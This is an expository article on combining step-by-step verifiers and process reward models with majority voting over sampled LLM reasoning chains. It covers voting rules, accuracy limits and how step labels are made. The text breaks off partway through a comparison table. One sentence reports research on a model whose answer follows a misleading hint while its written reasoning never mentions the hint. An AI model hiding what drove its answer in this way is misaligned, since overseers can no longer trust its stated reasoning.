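# Combining Step-by-Step Verification with Voting over Sampled Reasoning Chains

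## Reasoning chains, step checks and the places where votes are taken

When a large language model solves an arithmetic or logic problem, its answer may look right but be wrong. Researchers have developed two broad remedies. One is to ask the model the same question many times and take a vote among its answers. The other is to have it write out its reasoning and then check each step. It makes sense to combine them because they rely on different evidence, namely agreement among answers and the soundness of the reasoning. The literature on combining them can be confusing because "voting" refers to several operations that have little in common except counting.

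### Reasoning chains and why they differ

A reasoning chain is one written solution from a model, consisting of a series of steps and then a final answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a question about how many cars are in a parking lot after 2 more join the 3 already there. A model could reply with just "5". Under chain-of-thought prompting, which usually means showing the model a few worked solutions first, it writes that there are 3 cars already, 2 more arrive, 3 + 2 = 5, and the answer is 5.

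Ask again and the same model may write a different chain. The reason lies in how it picks words. Text comes out one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For every token $i$ in its vocabulary the model computes a score $z_i$, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The number $T$ is the temperature, which the user can set. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case with four candidate tokens whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The top candidate's probability is 0.869 at a temperature of 0.5, 0.637 at 1 and 0.453 at 2, because a higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly. The software then draws a token at random with these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model computes the next set of scores from the lengthened text. A single different draw therefore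 changes the conditions for everything that follows, so one chain may set up an equation while another tries small numbers.

The formula doesn't work at a temperature of zero, so most software takes the highest-scoring token instead. Without a random draw, every run should in principle give the same chain, which leaves nothing to vote on. In practice, the output can still vary. Hydari and Iqbal explain that commercial services process many users' requests together, and that the make-up of a batch can shift the scores very slightly. If two tokens are almost tied, this may change which one is chosen. Voting schemes sample at a temperature above zero rather than rely on these small shifts to produce different chains.

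### What a step verifier does

A step verifier is a model or program that judges whether one step of a chain is correct. It typically receives the question, the earlier steps and the step to be judged, and returns a yes or no, though some verifiers return a number instead. A process reward model (PRM) is trained to give each step such a score, and users can pick a threshold below which a step fails. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a collection of human-graded solutions for testing verifiers, has two tasks: labeling every step and identifying the first step that contains a mistake.

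*Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ling, Fang and colleagues, 2023) includes, near its start, a reasoning chain that shows what a step check is for. The problem is to find how many percentage points more likely it is to roll more than 3 on a six-sided die than to roll an even number twice in a row. Three of the six faces are greater than 3, so the first probability is 1/2. The probability of an even number is also 1/2, so the probability of two in a row is 1/4. The difference is 1/4, or 25 percentage points.

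GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, reasoned as follows:

1. Two of the six outcomes are greater than 3, so the probability is 1/3.
2. Three of the 36 possible pairs of rolls (2-4, 4-6 and 6-2) are two even numbers in a row, so the probability is 1/12.
3. 1/3 − 1/12 = 1/4, so the first event is 25% more likely.

The first step counts too few faces, since 4, 5 and 6 make three. The second leaves out six of the nine pairs of even numbers. Each probability is therefore too small by 1/6, so the errors cancel in the subtraction and the chain reaches the correct answer of 25%. Anyone who compared only the final answer with the answer key would mark it right.

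A good step verifier should reject steps 1 and 2. Whether it should reject step 3 depends on the standard. Ling and colleagues call a step valid if it follows from its premises, which include the earlier steps, so the subtraction in step 3 passes because 1/3 minus 1/12 is 1/4. The graders of Pandit and colleagues follow a stricter rule and mark any step derived from an earlier mistake as a mistake. The chain fails under both standards. But a verifier that is perfect by one standard would score lower under the other, so step-level scores from different papers may not be directly comparable.

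A verifier can miss flawed chains or flag sound ones. The catch rate is the share of flawed chains that it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound chains that it flags. Suppose 40 of 100 chains are flawed and 60 are sound, and a verifier flags 30 of the flawed ones and 6 of the sound ones. Its catch rate is 30/40, or 75%, and its false alarm rate is 6/60, or 10%. The same definitions work for single steps. Neither rate is informative alone, since a program that flags everything has a catch rate of 100%.

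The original papers use other names for these quantities because they define a "positive" differently. Pandit and colleagues count a correct step or solution as a positive, so they call the catch rate the true negative rate. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, report a false positive rate, which is the share of wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. This equals one minus the catch rate, or 25% in the example above. The proof-level results in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) count a proof with at least one incorrect step as a positive, so the catch rate is called recall.

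*When Verification Fails* (2026) uses the term "lucky catch" for cases where a verifier rejects a wrong solution for a wrong or unrelated reason. A verifier that rejected the die chain by disputing its subtraction would be similarly lucky, and a plain catch rate would count the rejection as a full success.

### Four places for a vote

An option has a majority if it gets more than half of the votes and a plurality if it gets more than any other option. Suppose ten chains for the die problem answer 25 four times, 50 three times, 12 twice and 8 once. Then 25 has a plurality, but no answer has a majority. With yes-or-no verdicts and an odd number of votes, the leading option always has a majority. A unanimity rule is much stricter, because the system accepts something only if every vote is favourable, so each voter has a veto.

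**Final answers of several chains.** Sample $m$ chains, read off the final answers $a_1, \dots, a_m$, and return the most common one:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$ equals 1 when chain $i$ gives the answer $a$ and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues named this method self-consistency. They describe it as a majority vote, as many later papers do, but the formula requires only a plurality. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) uses the term "majority" more carefully and handles ties by calculating how often a random pick among the tied answers would be right.

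The steps play no part in this vote, so the faulty die chain counts as one full vote for 25, the same as a flawless chain. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that sound chains tend to reach the same answer even when their steps differ, while mistaken chains tend to reach different answers. This hypothesis makes the method plausible, but it fails when there is a shared error, meaning that several chains make the same mistake and their agreement is misleading. Sampling does not prevent shared errors. The random draws for each chain are independent, but all the chains come from one model with the same tendencies. The method also needs answers that a program can match against each other, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. It does not suit proofs, since two proofs of a theorem will hardly ever match word for word.

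**Steps of one chain.** Here the votes are verdicts on different claims, and the usual rule is unanimity. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) writes the rule as a product. If $V(s_i)$ is 1 for a correct step and 0 for an incorrect one, a solution with $n$ steps has the verdict

$$V(S) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} V(s_i)$$

so one zero makes the whole product zero. This is the simplest example of a chain score, a single number or verdict for a whole chain, computed from the verdicts on its steps. A majority would be an odd choice in this place. Nine sound steps do not rescue a tenth that divides by zero, if the conclusion rests on it.

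That last condition matters, though, because, as *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) points out, an error may occur in an approach that the model later abandons or in a side remark, or the model may correct it before the conclusion. Such errors don't invalidate the argument for the answer, but a unanimity rule applied to every sentence of a long, exploratory chain would still reject the chain.

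**Repeated checks of the same step or chain.** Many verifiers are language models, and a sampled verifier can pass a step on one run and fail it on the next. Some methods therefore run the check several times and pool the verdicts. Ling and colleagues take a majority vote over the repeated verdicts on each step. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* instead rejects a proof if any run flags any step. Choosing between these rules means trading missed errors against false alarms, because when one objection is enough to reject, extra checks can only raise both the share of flawed proofs caught and the share of correct proofs rejected.

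Votes can be taken on candidate next steps while a chain is still growing. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that splits a task into the smallest possible steps and votes on each before going on. MAKER samples the next step repeatedly until one candidate leads every other by $k$ votes. With $k = 3$, voting ends at a tally of 4 to 1 but not at 3 to 1. MAKER then adds the winning step to the solution, discards the other candidates, and starts the next round from there.

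Each vote is a proposed step that nobody has judged, although the process can look like repeated checking. Agreement is used as a proxy for correctness, as it is in voting over final answers, but here the vote is on a single step. Meyerson and colleagues state that for this to work, the model must be likely to produce the correct step, and no incorrect step may be more likely. If the model usually makes the same mistake at some point, the vote will select that mistake and later steps will build on it.

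A system can vote in more than one of these places. Ling and colleagues' system, for example, takes a majority vote over repeated checks, keeps only the chains in which every step passes, and then takes a vote over the remaining chains' answers. Readers therefore learn very little from the phrase "uses majority voting" unless they know what the votes are.

### Three meanings of trust

People who say that checking or voting makes a model more trustworthy may have quite different things in mind.

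They may mean that the system answers a larger share of all questions correctly, which is ordinary accuracy. A related figure, pass@n, is the share of problems on which at least one of $n$ chains reaches the correct answer. It is easy to overinterpret because it does not measure whether a system can identify that answer. It is an upper bound on the accuracy of any method that must choose one of the $n$ answers.

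Or they may mean that an answer is likely to be right given that the system chose to return it. This differs from plain accuracy when a system can withhold answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, imagine two models. One answers 5% of the questions and gets 99% of those right; the other answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first model's answers are more likely to be right, but it correctly answers fewer than 5% of all questions, against 72% for the second. These figures don't show which model is better at choosing when to withhold an answer, since the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. Any figure for the accuracy of a system's answers therefore needs to be reported with its answer rate, the share of questions it answers.

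The earlier example shows how a verifier affects this second kind of trust. Take "flawed" to mean that the chain's answer is wrong. The verifier passes 54 of the 60 right answers and 10 of the 40 wrong ones, so 54 of the 64 accepted answers are right, or 84%. In general, with solver accuracy $a$, catch rate $c$ and false alarm rate $f$, the share of accepted answers that are right is

$$\frac{a(1-f)}{a(1-f) + (1-a)(1-c)}$$

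Lu and colleagues call this share the verifier's precision, and they call the difference between it and the solver's own accuracy the verifier gain, which is 24 percentage points here. If the questions are harder and only 20 of 100 answers are right, the same verifier passes 18 right answers and 20 wrong ones. The gain is slightly larger, at 27 points, but most of the accepted answers are wrong. How far to trust an accepted answer therefore depends on the solver's accuracy as well as the verifier's catch rate and false alarm rate.

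The remaining meaning is that the written reasoning is valid. The die chain has a correct answer but two false steps, so it meets the first standard and fails this one. The false steps don't matter to someone who only wants the 25%, but they do matter to someone who wants to reuse the method, because the same reasoning wrongly gives 1/3 for the chance of rolling more than 3 on its own.

Invalid reasoning can reach a right answer in several ways. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, describe numerical coincidences, as when a solver "simplifies" 16/64 by striking out the two sixes and correctly gets 1/4. They also describe miracle steps, where a confused derivation suddenly produces the right expression with no justification. They therefore use two versions of pass@n, an ordinary one that checks only the final answer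 and a verified one that also requires sound reasoning. A wrong answer always means that a step was invalid or the question was misread, but a right answer doesn't guarantee that the steps were valid. A filter on steps may therefore discard correct answers even when it works as intended.

A model may not have reached its answer through the reasoning it wrote, even if that reasoning is valid. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a model whose final answer changes to match a misleading hint in the prompt, while its written reasoning barely changes and never mentions the hint. A step verifier checks only the written reasoning, so it can't confirm that the model reached its answer that way.

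## Voting on the final answer: what it gains and where it stops

### Self-consistency and its gains

Wang and colleagues tested self-consistency by sampling 40 chains per question. For arithmetic questions, the prompt included eight worked solutions. A short program extracted whatever followed "The answer is" in each chain and counted the answers. Much of the method's appeal is that it needs no training and no second model.

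There is another way to read the vote count, and it explains most of what follows. A model can reach an answer $a$ to a question $q$ through many different chains $r$, and its total probability of giving that answer is the sum over all of them:

$$p(a \mid q) = \sum_r p(r, a \mid q)$$

There are far too many possible chains for anyone to compute this sum. But each sampled chain is a random draw from the same distribution, so the share of $n$ chains that end in $a$ is an estimate of it:

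$$\hat{p}(a \mid q) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

The vote returns the answer with the largest estimate. The usual alternative, greedy decoding (a temperature of zero), follows only one chain, which may end in an answer that few other chains reach.

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, voting raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, then Google's largest language model, from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%. Gains elsewhere were often smaller. UL2, a much weaker model, went from 4.1% to 7.3% on the same problems, and PaLM went from 79.0% to 80.7% on a set of commonsense questions. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the model's length-adjusted probability for the chain. With these weights, PaLM scored 74.1% on GSM8K, about the same as without them, because it gave all its chains roughly equal probabilities.

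Voting still helps newer models. *Frustratingly Easy Majority Voting Using Length Conditioning* (Parascandolo, Sangineto and colleagues, 2026) reports results for three reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains before they answer. With only four chains per question, voting averaged 71.8% on contest mathematics and graduate-level science, compared with 64.5% for greedy decoding, and it scored higher in eleven of the twelve pairings of model and test. In *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025), OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b averaged 75.6% on a 2025 mathematics contest with single chains and 86.7% with a vote over 512 chains.

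### Why counting helps

The classic explanation is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each of five chains is independently right with probability 0.6. The vote is right if three, four or five of them are:

$$10(0.6)^3(0.4)^2 + 5(0.6)^4(0.4) + (0.6)^5 = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683$$

If each chain is right 60% of the time, a majority vote is right 68% of the time with five chains, 85% with 25, and 98% with 101. By the same arithmetic, voting lowers accuracy when each chain is more likely to be wrong than right. If each chain is right 40% of the time, the vote is right 32% of the time with five chains and 15% with 25.

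Voting can help even on a question the model gets right less than half the time, because the correct answer only needs more votes than each wrong answer separately. It would not help on such a question if every wrong chain gave the same wrong answer. Suppose the correct answer has probability 0.4 and six wrong answers have probability 0.1 each. In a vote over five chains, two correct votes are often enough. The three wrong votes all differ 56% of the time, so the correct answer wins, and exactly two of them match 42% of the time, which produces a tie. Across all cases, with ties broken at random, the vote is right 60% of the time.

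| Probabilities for one question | One chain | Five chains | Very many chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct 0.6, one wrong answer 0.4 | 60% | 68% | 100% |
| Correct 0.4, one wrong answer 0.6 | 40% | 32% | 0% |
| Correct 0.4, six wrong answers 0.1 each | 40% | 60% | 100% |

The last two rows have the same single-chain accuracy but opposite outcomes, because they differ in whether the errors scatter across different wrong answers, which accuracy doesn't measure.

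### The vote settles on the most common answer

The last column of the table follows from a general result that Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts*. As the number of chains grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability $p(a \mid q)$, by the law of large numbers, so the vote settles on the model's most common answer. The vote's accuracy on the question therefore goes to 100% if that answer is correct and to zero if it is wrong. Even when it is wrong, pass@n goes to 100% as long as the model has any chance of reaching the correct answer.

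In the second row of the table, for example, at least one of five chains reaches the correct answer 92% of the time, but the vote is right only 32% of the time. Sampling more chains raises the first figure and lowers the second.

Averaged over a set of questions, the vote's accuracy converges to the share of questions whose most common answer is correct:

$$\pi_{\text{mode}} = P_q\left(a_q^{*} = c_q\right)$$

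Here $a_q^{*}$ is the most common answer to question $q$ and $c_q$ is the correct one. This value is a limit, though Bay and Yearick call it a ceiling, and accuracy with a small number of votes can exceed it. Suppose half the questions on a test are easy, with single-chain accuracy of 80%, half are slightly too hard, at 45%, and each question has only one possible wrong answer. A single chain averages 62.5%. Five votes give 67%, 25 votes give 65%, and the limit is 50%. Accuracy rises and then falls because voting improves results on the easy questions faster than it worsens them on the hard ones. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, credits Chen and colleagues with finding this pattern in 2024 and tracing it to the same mixture of easy and hard questions.

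How fast a question settles depends on the gap $\gamma$ between the probabilities of its most common answer and the runner-up. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) includes a bound that covers self-consistency: if there are $A$ possible answers, the vote returns the most common one with probability at least

$$1 - (A-1)\,e^{-n\gamma^2/2}$$

In the third row of the table, the gap $\gamma$ is 0.3 and $A$ is 7, so 100 chains guarantee a probability of at least 93%. If the gap were 0.05, the same guarantee would take 3,600 chains, since the number needed grows with $1/\gamma^2$. The bound is conservative, and fewer chains are usually enough. Still, when two answers are almost equally likely, it takes many chains to identify the more likely one, and doing so helps only if that answer is right.

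Bahuguna tested voting on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions, with 64 chains per question from each of two small models. Compared with a single chain, voting lowered expected accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama-3-8B.

These findings are consistent because the possible losses on a question are smaller than the possible gains. If the most common answer is wrong, the correct one has a probability below one half, so voting can lower accuracy by at most 50 points. If the most common answer is right and there are four options, its probability is above one quarter, so voting can raise accuracy by up to 75 points. The worst loss Bahuguna observed was 47 points and the best gain was 70. On these figures, voting is still the better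 choice for someone who cannot tell the two kinds of question apart, though the benefit is small. Llama's results are also weak evidence here, because it barely beats random guessing on this test.

### How far the vote falls short of pass@n

Bay and Yearick measured the gap on logs that other researchers had released. One log holds 256 chains for each of the 500 competition problems in MATH-500, all from Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model from Meta. A single chain is right about 27% of the time. Pass@n rises to 88% at 256 chains, but the vote's accuracy levels off at 45% by about 64 chains. For more than four problems in ten, the model produced the correct answer in at least one chain but the vote selected a different one.

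For GSM8K, the logs go up to 10,000 chains per problem. With Llama-3-8B, pass@n reaches 1.00 and voting reaches 0.87. The gap is smaller with Llama-3-70B, where pass@n reaches 1.00 and voting reaches 0.97. At this scale, a pass@n of 1.00 is limited evidence of correct reasoning, because most GSM8K answers are modest whole numbers and a model may well hit some of them through bad reasoning in 10,000 attempts.

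The MATH-500 log also shows that voting benefits when wrong chains scatter across different answers. The model gets more than half of its chains right on only 20% of the problems, but the vote picks the right answer on 45%. More than half of the vote's successes are therefore on problems where most chains are wrong but no single wrong answer is as common as the right one.

The gap is smaller in stronger models, but it persists. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, gave 150 recent contest questions to three open reasoning models and sampled 16 chains for each. The vote was right in 78.4% of cases, and at least one chain reached the correct answer in 87.7%. A correct answer was therefore available for only 43% of the wrong votes (95% confidence interval, 32% to 56%). Even with a perfect step verifier, the methods in the following sections that pick among existing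 chains could fix fewer than half of these errors, and the rest would need new chains.

Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, describes a similar shortfall for gpt-oss-120b on 50 olympiad-level problems. Voting over eight chains produced an average of 39.3 correct answers across 21 runs, and 42 in the best run, while pass@20 was about 45.5. Some of the difference would disappear if both figures used the same number of chains.

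Voting depends heavily on wrong answers being scattered, so that few of them agree. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested whether they scatter less when a model reasons at length. The study compared two sizes of Qwen3 with long reasoning switched on and off, so differences in training cannot explain the results. With reasoning on, the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem match rose in all ten combinations of model size and test. On MATH-500, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model and from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger one. Other things being equal, this makes a wrong answer more likely to win the vote.

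But reasoning also makes the model right more often. With reasoning, the share of problems on which fewer than half the chains were correct fell from 37% to 14% on average. The two effects roughly cancelled on MATH-500. Across the eight model settings Althoubi tested there, voting over eight chains removed about a quarter of a single chain's errors, with or without reasoning.

### Correlated results without dependent votes

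Bay and Yearick find a large correlation, between about 0.4 and 0.6, among the results of different attempts at the same problem, but it comes almost entirely from some problems being harder than others. Their measurements are evidence against a common explanation for the vote's limit, which is that the chains are not independent, so a hundred votes carry only as much information as a few.

A small example makes the difference clear. Let half the problems in a test have a success rate of 85% and the other half 15%. The average is 50%. If someone picks a problem at random and sees the first attempt succeed, it is probably one of the easy ones, so the second attempt will probably succeed too. The correlation is the variance of the success rate $\theta$ across problems, divided by the variance of a single right-or-wrong result with average accuracy $s$:

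$$\rho = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\theta)}{s(1-s)} = \frac{0.35^2}{0.5 \times 0.5} = 0.49$$

Yet once the problem is fixed, the attempts in this example are completely independent. The first result has no influence on the second.

The correlation does matter to anyone who wants to estimate a model's average accuracy. For that purpose, $n$ attempts per problem are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

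independent ones, which can never exceed $1/\rho$. At a correlation of 0.5, ten thousand attempts at each problem are worth about two, and the money would be better spent on more problems. It would be a mistake to read this as saying that ten thousand votes on one question are worth two votes.

To look for real dependence, Bay and Yearick compared five separate sessions of the same small Llama model on MATH-500 to see whether its success rate on a given problem drifted between them. The resulting correlation was about 0.0007. They tested only one model at one temperature, but the result suggests that repeated chains behave very much like independent draws from a fixed distribution, so Condorcet's assumption of independence holds well enough. His other assumption, that the correct answer is the most likely one, fails on some questions no matter how many chains are drawn.

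This also helps explain a disappointing experiment by Nitarach, who tried to make the votes more varied by giving chains different instructions, such as to start with small cases or to work backwards. The three mixtures scored 38, 40 and 40 out of 50, against an average of 39.3 for identical instructions. Changing the model had a much larger effect, with the smaller gpt-oss-20b averaging 31 at eight chains per problem. A better model has a different distribution of answers, and its most common answer is correct on more problems.

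### When several answers are valid

So far each question has had one correct answer, but many questions have more than one. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues, 2026) studies questions about cause and effect. A typical question gives a diagram of which variables influence which, and asks for any set of variables that a researcher could adjust for to measure one variable's effect on another without distortion from common causes. Several sets may work. These are distinct answers, not different spellings of one, so standardizing how answers are written won't merge their votes.

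Suppose a model gives one of four valid answers 60% of the time, each equally often, and the same invalid answer the other 40%. Each valid answer has a probability of only 0.15, so the invalid one wins a vote over many chains, even though a single chain is right 60% of the time.

Vaidya and colleagues prove a theorem about how certain this failure becomes. If one invalid answer is more probable than every valid answer by at least $\delta$, and the model gives $V$ different valid answers with some positive probability, then

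$$P(\text{the vote returns a valid answer}) \le V e^{-n\delta^2/2}$$

The reasoning is the same as for the earlier bound on how fast a vote settles, except that here the vote settles on a wrong answer. In the example, $V$ is 4 and $\delta$ is 0.25, so the vote is right at most 18% of the time with 100 chains and less than 1% of the time with 200. The vote would still settle on the wrong answer if there were only two valid answers, since each would have probability 0.3 and the wrong answer has probability 0.4.

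By a lemma in *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026), if a question has at most $\ell$ correct answers, the plurality answer can be invalid only if at least $1/(\ell+1)$ of the votes are invalid. That fraction is one half with one correct answer and one fifth with four, so with four correct answers the vote can fail in the worst case even when 80% of the votes are valid. Such a vote usually still picks a valid answer, because the worst case requires the valid votes to split evenly and the invalid ones to agree.

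Vaidya and colleagues looked at 576 sets of sampled chains that each contained at least one valid answer, and in 39% of them an invalid answer got the most votes. They then compared voting with a program that checks each chain against the rules of causal inference and picks the one that passes the most checks. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the program's lead over the vote grew from 7.7 percentage points with two chains to 25.4 points with 32. The vote reached 32.5% and stopped improving between 16 and 32 chains, while the program reached 57.9%. On these questions the program applies the same test of validity as the grading, so the result is better evidence of what an exact checker can achieve than of how ordinary step verifiers would perform.

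### What the vote leaves unused

The vote uses only the final answer from each chain, and sampling more chains doesn't make up for losing the reasoning. Ma and Zhang had each model write eight further chains per question and replaced the original answer only if at least seven of the eight agreed on a different one, which never happened. When they had the model write eight programs instead, ran them, and required six to agree, the programs corrected about 2.6 wrong answers per 100 cases and made no right answers wrong. Ma and Zhang did not isolate the reason, but the programs at least add calculations that the original chains lacked.

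Researchers have tried to improve on plain voting, without sampling more chains, by giving some votes more weight. Parascandolo and colleagues favour shorter chains, since long ones are wrong more often, and this raised their average score with four chains from 71.8% to 73.7%. Althoubi tested weights based on length, token probabilities and several other signals, but none of 280 combinations of method, model and test gave a statistically significant improvement. The weighted vote picked a different answer from the plain one only 1.5% of the time. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) also takes its weights from the chains. At its largest computing budget, one version scored 61.6% on the AIME 2025 mathematics contest against 56.9% for the plain vote, but on another contest it scored 44.7% against 45.8%.

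A program can measure a chain's length and token probability without understanding the argument, but judging whether each step follows from the ones before it requires that understanding. Vaidya and colleagues' checker tests for this validity, and also checks that each chain has the right parts in the right format. Across 1,111 sets of chains, it picked a correct answer 42.1% of the time, against about 31% for the vote. When they removed the validity test and kept only the other checks, the figure fell to 23.5%.

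## Checking single steps and turning the verdicts into a score for the chain

Vaidya and colleagues could test validity with a program because the rules of causal inference are short and exact. Few subjects have rules like that, and most step verifiers are language models, which make mistakes of their own. Even a small error rate per step can become a large one over a whole chain.

### Process reward models and their labels

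Developers typically build a PRM by taking an ordinary language model and replacing the part that predicts the next token with a small network that outputs a score, usually between 0 and 1. This kind of PRM outputs no explanation, so the user can't tell from a low score what is wrong.

A PRM learns from labeled steps. Lightman and colleagues published the best-known set, PRM800K, in 2023. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) notes that human annotators had to supply 800,000 step labels to cover just 12,000 problems.

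*Math-Shepherd* (2023) introduced a way to do without the annotators. To label step $t$, a language model continues the chain from that point $K$ times, and a program counts how many continuations reach the known correct answer:

$$\ell_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}(\text{continuation } k \text{ reaches the correct answer})$$

Many developers turn this share into a yes or no, but they use different cutoffs. *DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026), which trains a PRM for questions about gene activity, uses one half. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) passes a step if at least one of eight continuations succeeds, and its PRMs got worse as the cutoff was raised.

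Sampling continuations for every step takes a lot of compute. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes how an earlier system, OmegaPRM, reduces this by using binary search to look for the first error. It tests the middle of the chain, and if continuations from there still succeed, it searches the later half. A 20-step chain then needs about five tests instead of 20. The search makes sense if each label applies to the whole chain up to a given step, as *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) defines it, because an error in one such stretch is also in every longer one.

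These labels can be wrong about whether a step is correct, because they measure whether the model can still reach the right answer from it. The die chain began with a false step and still arrived at 25%, so a continuation like that one would count in favor of the false step. A weak model may also fail to reach the right answer from a correct step.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues compared sources of labels by training PRMs on each and testing them on *ProcessBench* (2024), a set of 3,400 solutions to math problems in which human experts marked the first faulty step. ProcessBench scores run from 0 to 100.

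| Source of step labels | Training examples | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 28.9 |
| Sampled continuations, new data | 860,000 | 40.1 |
| Prompted language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 |
| Human annotators, PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5 |

The human labels gave the best results with the least data. But when the same PRMs had to pick the best of eight chains, the PRM trained on the new continuation data averaged 65.9% correct answers, ahead of the one trained on human labels at 64.9%. A plain vote over the eight chains got 66.2%. Continuation labels seem to teach a PRM to predict whether the final answer will be correct, which helps in choosing answers but not in finding errors. The researchers then kept only the chains on which the judge and the continuations agreed about where the first error was, roughly 40% of the data. PRMs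 trained on the filtered data scored 73.5 and 78.3 on ProcessBench.

Rahman and colleagues label steps without annotators or known answers. A model with 14 billion parameters wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 math problems, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, checked every solution 16 times. The majority verdict on each step became its label. A PRM trained on these labels scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 63.9 for labels from a single check and 66.4 for labels from a verifier that saw the correct answer. Rahman and colleagues' explanation for the 66.4 is that seeing the answer biases the verifier toward accepting flawed steps in chains that end correctly and rejecting sound steps in chains that don't.

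They also labeled 788 steps themselves without seeing the model's labels. The majority verdicts agreed with their labels on 89% of the steps, and the single checks on 76%. This is more direct evidence that pooling improves labels, although the steps come from only 75 solutions. Pooling can remove mistakes that vary from one check to the next. But if Qwen3-32B consistently misjudges a certain kind of step, most of the 16 checks will give the wrong label and the PRM will learn it.

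### Verifiers that write out a critique

A critique-writing verifier takes the same input as a PRM but writes an analysis of each step before giving its verdict. It can redo a calculation or test a claim on an example, and a person can read its objection. More reasoning often helps. For example, Pandit and colleagues raised the step-level score of gpt-oss-120b from 61.5 to 74.6 by changing its reasoning setting from low to high.

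Written reasons don't always lead to better verdicts. Rahman and colleagues trained a second PRM that explained each verdict, and it scored 65.7 on ProcessBench, 1.8 points below the one that gave verdicts alone. But the explaining PRM provided more useful rewards for training a solver, which reached an average accuracy of 47.4% with it and 44.1% with the other.

Most verifiers judge a step only from what comes before it, so in long exploratory chains they may mistake a detour for an error. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a verifier that writes critiques and also reads the later steps and its own earlier verdicts. Without the later steps, it found the first error in 49.2% of cases and pointed to the wrong step in 37.6%. With them, it pointed to the wrong step in 15.7%. The drawback is that GPRM can't judge a step in an unfinished chain until a model completes the chain.

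Pandit and colleagues examined flawed steps in olympiad solutions that ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong verifier, accepted as correct. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one input. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 argued by cases but left some out. Such errors are hard to spot because they are omissions.

### Formal proof checkers

A formal proof checker, such as Lean or Isabelle, takes a statement and a proof in a formal language and accepts the proof only if every inference follows a fixed rule. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) includes a short proof in this style that A implies (B implies A). Line 1 assumes A, line 2 assumes B, and line 3 states A, which holds by line 1. Line 4 concludes that B implies A, and one more use of the same rule gives the full claim. To check each line, the checker needs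 only the rule and the earlier lines cited there. More generally, *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) contrasts PRMs, which predict whether a step is right, with programs that check it.

With a formal checker, the rule that every step must pass is sound. If each line follows from the assumptions and the lines before it, then the last line follows from the assumptions. No probabilities are involved, so a long proof is as reliable as a short one.

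That guarantee covers only the formal statement. A translator, often a language model, first has to put the question and the reasoning into formal language, and the translation can be wrong. Suppose that in the die problem the translator writes "greater than 4" where the question says "greater than 3". Two faces of a die are greater than 4, so the checker accepts the false first step. Rejections are also ambiguous, because the step may be wrong or the translator may have left out a detail that any reader would fill in.

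*LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean only to label training data, then trains a verifier that reads ordinary language. The trained verifier can check steps without translating them into Lean. But its verdicts are again predictions, so Lean's guarantee does not cover them.

### From step scores to a chain score

Let $r_i$ be the score of step $i$ in a chain of $n$ steps. The strict rule, a unanimity rule over steps, passes the chain only if every $r_i$ is above some threshold. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) multiplies the scores instead:

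$$R = \prod_{i=1}^{n} r_i$$

If each $r_i$ is the probability that step $i$ is correct given that the earlier steps are, then $R$ is the probability that the whole chain is correct. Other systems take the lowest score, the last score or the mean. The choice can change which chain looks best, as three made-up chains show:

| Chain | Strict rule (threshold 0.5) | Product | Minimum | Last step | Mean |
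|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 20 steps at 0.98 | pass | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
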